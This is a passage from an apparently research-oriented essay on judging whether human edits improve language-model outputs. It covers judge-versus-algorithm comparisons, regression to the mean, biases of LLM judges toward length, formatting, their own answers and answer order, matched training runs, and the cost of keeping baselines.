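On average, the misconduct rate among defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, with a standard error of 6 points. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen defendants at random, though that estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people the judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone, so the people they detained were, on average, less risky than those they released.

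Although the judges handled about 600 cases each on average, Angelova and colleagues considered most individual scores too imprecise to identify the good judges, so they reported shares of the group instead. But the differences between judges were not just luck. For the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half of their records, the correlation between scores in the two halves was 0.64 after the researchers allowed for noise.

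Skilled judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as less skilled judges and had no more experience. In a survey, skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while less skilled judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. The algorithm used none of these factors, so both groups were drawing on extra information, but only the skilled judges used it well.

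The results depend on extending those lines correctly, although other estimation methods gave similar answers. They also come from one city and one simple algorithm, so there is no reason to expect that 10% of annotators will beat a language model.

The method is more useful to an editing team than the percentages. The team should assign outputs to annotators at random, since otherwise whoever gets the hardest ones will look the worst or the best. It should also consider how often each annotator edits. Suppose one annotator edits 10 outputs out of 100, improving 9 and harming 1, while another edits 60, improving 40 and harming 20. The first has a better success rate (90% against 67%), but the second has more net improvements (20 against 8). Which record is better depends on how serious the harmful edits are.

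A team that keeps both the edited and unedited versions can have raters compare them, so it doesn't have the court's problem of missing outcomes. If the team relies on users' reactions instead, it has the same problem, because users react only to the version they receive.

### Biases in judging edits

Editors shouldn't score their own work. In LAMP, the writers rated each paragraph before and after editing it, partly to motivate them. One writer's median rating for the originals was 7 out of 10 and another's was 2. The researchers rescaled the ratings to allow for such differences, but rescaling can't correct for a writer's wish to see an improvement. Fildes and Goodwin similarly found that forecasters were too confident in their own adjustments.

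Even an independent judge can report an improvement that never happened if the team edits only outputs that scored poorly. Extreme scores are partly luck, so a second measurement tends to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, explains that the effect is stronger when measurements are noisy and when researchers follow up only cases selected by their first score. Suppose outputs average 6 out of 10 and half the variation in ratings is noise. Outputs rated 3 will average 4.5 on a second rating, even without edits. If the edited versions average 5, they appear to have gained 2 points, but only 0.5 of that comes from editing.

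Medical researchers face the same problem because people seek treatment when they feel worst and often improve anyway. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* explains that comparing treated patients with a placebo group removes this effect, since the placebo group would improve by the same amount. An editing team can leave some of the poor outputs unedited and have judges rate them again. More simply, it can ignore the score that led to the edit and have new judges compare the edited and unedited versions side by side.

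Length is harder to deal with. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four language model judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs where they reached a decision, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested model judges in several languages, found that when people called a pair a tie and the models didn't, the models chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. People have the same tendency, sometimes strongly. When rating relevance in Hindi, they preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time.

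A longer answer may really be better. In the original comparisons for *JudgmentBench*, the longer output was also the higher-quality one 99.3% of the time, so a preference for length would have looked like good judgment. The researchers then rewrote the outputs to reverse which was longer and had 12 annotators judge 300 pairs again. They concluded that even this couldn't separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, because the longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed more than the length.

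A team can at least estimate how much of its result depends on length by fitting

$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta \ln\frac{\text{length of } y'}{\text{length of } y}\right)$$

Here α measures the preference for an edit over the original when both are the same length, and β measures how much length matters. If α is 0 and β is 1, same-length edits win half the time, while edits that double the length win two thirds of the time. If edits win mostly by being longer, the team should have someone check whether the added text is correct and useful before giving the annotators credit.

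Model judges cost far less than people, but they tend to favor text that reads as if a model wrote it, and human edits often make text read less that way. This may be why GPT-4o did worse than guessing at matching the LAMP writers' rankings. Model judges can also favor formatting more than people do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which one version used markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Two human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The test used only 30 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

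Some models also favor their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates this bias from real differences in quality by subtracting reference judgments from the model's scores, and still finds it, including in reasoning models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models judge lists of story constraints, all drawn from the same pool so that writing style couldn't reveal the source. Without labels, the models showed no preference for their own selections, but they gave higher scores to anything labeled as their own, even when the label was false. A team should therefore remove any sign of which version a person edited, although it can't remove the style.

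Each pair also needs to be judged in both orders, because order affects the verdict. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favored whichever answer came first, in every language and on every criterion, and gave the same verdict only 62% to 66% of the time when the order changed.

People can then correct the model judge's estimate by judging a random sample of the same pairs. Suppose the model picks the edit in 48% of 5,000 pairs. On 300 of those pairs, people pick the edit 57% of the time and the model picks it 47% of the time. The corrected estimate is 48 + (57 − 47), or 58%. Most of its uncertainty comes from the 300 pairs, so this method still needs a reasonable number of human verdicts.

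### Matched training runs

Edits can pass all these checks and still make bad training data. Jeong and colleagues found that training on realistic edits to medical summaries made models less faithful to patients' records. Detecting this requires training copies of the same model on *y* and on *y'*, with the same prompts, number of examples and tuning effort. Judges then compare the two models' answers to new prompts without knowing which model wrote which.

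A third copy of the model should train on the strongest alternative that costs less than human editing, such as the best of several samples or a model's own revision. If *y'* beats *y* but loses to this alternative, the edits improved the data, but the team could have improved it more for less money. A copy with no further training is also worth including, because training on *y* may itself change the model.

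Each trained version needs several training runs because results vary by chance. Misra and colleagues ran each experiment three times. For SFT on partial edits to summaries, the number of changes per token had a standard deviation of 0.19 between runs. If two methods varied that much, three runs of each could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or more, which is larger than many of the gains developers hope for. The other methods usually varied much less, and a team can measure its own variation by repeating one run before planning the rest.

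The choice of test matters as much as the number of runs. Misra and colleagues tuned their methods by how well the models predicted held-out edits, and they suggest this may have led to poor settings for one method. A test that rewards resemblance to the edited text will favor a model trained on edits. Blind comparisons and fact checks avoid this bias, and fact checks are essential if the annotators had information the model lacked.

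The team can use the same method to test one group of edits. For example, it can train one model with the small edits and another with the original outputs in their place, which keeps the number of examples equal. Testing every annotator this way would usually cost too much, because one person's edits are too small a part of the data to change the model measurably.

### What to do with edits that score badly

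Losing one comparison to the original is a weak reason to drop an edit. Suppose 80% of edits are improvements and a judge picks the better version 75% of the time. An edit that loses one comparison still has a 57% chance of being an improvement. If a second, independent judge also prefers the original, the chance falls to 31%, and dropping the edit makes sense. A failed test or a confirmed factual error is enough to drop an edit without a second judge.

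When a developer drops an edit, the original output may still be poor. If it is, the developer should leave both versions out of SFT and sample a new answer. Dropping an edit also isn't enough reason to train the model to prefer the original, because that preference needs as much evidence as any other ranking.

When an edit mixes good and bad changes, the team can revert the bad ones, as Jeong and colleagues did with ungrounded changes. In the library example, the team would keep a corrected closing time but remove an added remark about repairs that the prompt doesn't mention. Someone should reread the result, since reverting one change can leave a sentence that no longer makes sense.

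The stated reasons can also show when to ask an annotator for feedback instead of edits. If checks keep confirming the faults an annotator points out but judges keep rejecting the repairs, the annotator can give feedback and leave the rewriting to a model. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) tried this with subject experts. When the experts chose a revised response as the best, 52% said it needed no further work, compared with 42% when they chose the original. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The stronger evidence for feedback comes from the programming experiments, where model repairs guided by human feedback worked about as well as human repairs.

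If a group of edits shows no benefit, such as small changes to answers that were already good, the team should stop asking for them. Annotators also need to be able to leave an output unchanged without losing pay, or they will keep making changes to show they did some work. Fildes and Goodwin recommend reviewing large errors to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The same applies here, because annotators who expect punishment may avoid hard outputs or give safe reasons for their edits.

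After dropping edits or annotators, the team should score the remaining ones on new comparisons. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't produce better final results in their experiments. New comparisons may therefore give a team a less biased estimate of the gain without improving its choices.

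### What it costs to keep baselines

Storing both versions costs almost nothing. If each record, including both versions, takes up 10 kilobytes, a million edits fit in 10 gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger concern, because a company that keeps drafts of medical notes or emails has more confidential text to protect and may need permission to keep it.

Most of the expense is judging. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid judges $35 an hour. If a judge gets through 20 pairs an hour, each verdict costs $1.75 and the 540 comparisons in the example cost about $945. That is 2.4% of the editing budget for a project that buys 10,000 edits at LAMP's price of $4 each. Three verdicts on each pair would cost about $2,800, or 7% of that budget. Using specialists such as doctors would raise the cost of both judging and editing.

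Matched training gets expensive as models get larger, because training three versions (on *y*, on *y'* and on the cheap alternative) three times each takes nine runs. A team can keep the cost down by starting with a small model, but the result may not carry over to a larger one, as NVIDIA found with its editing models.
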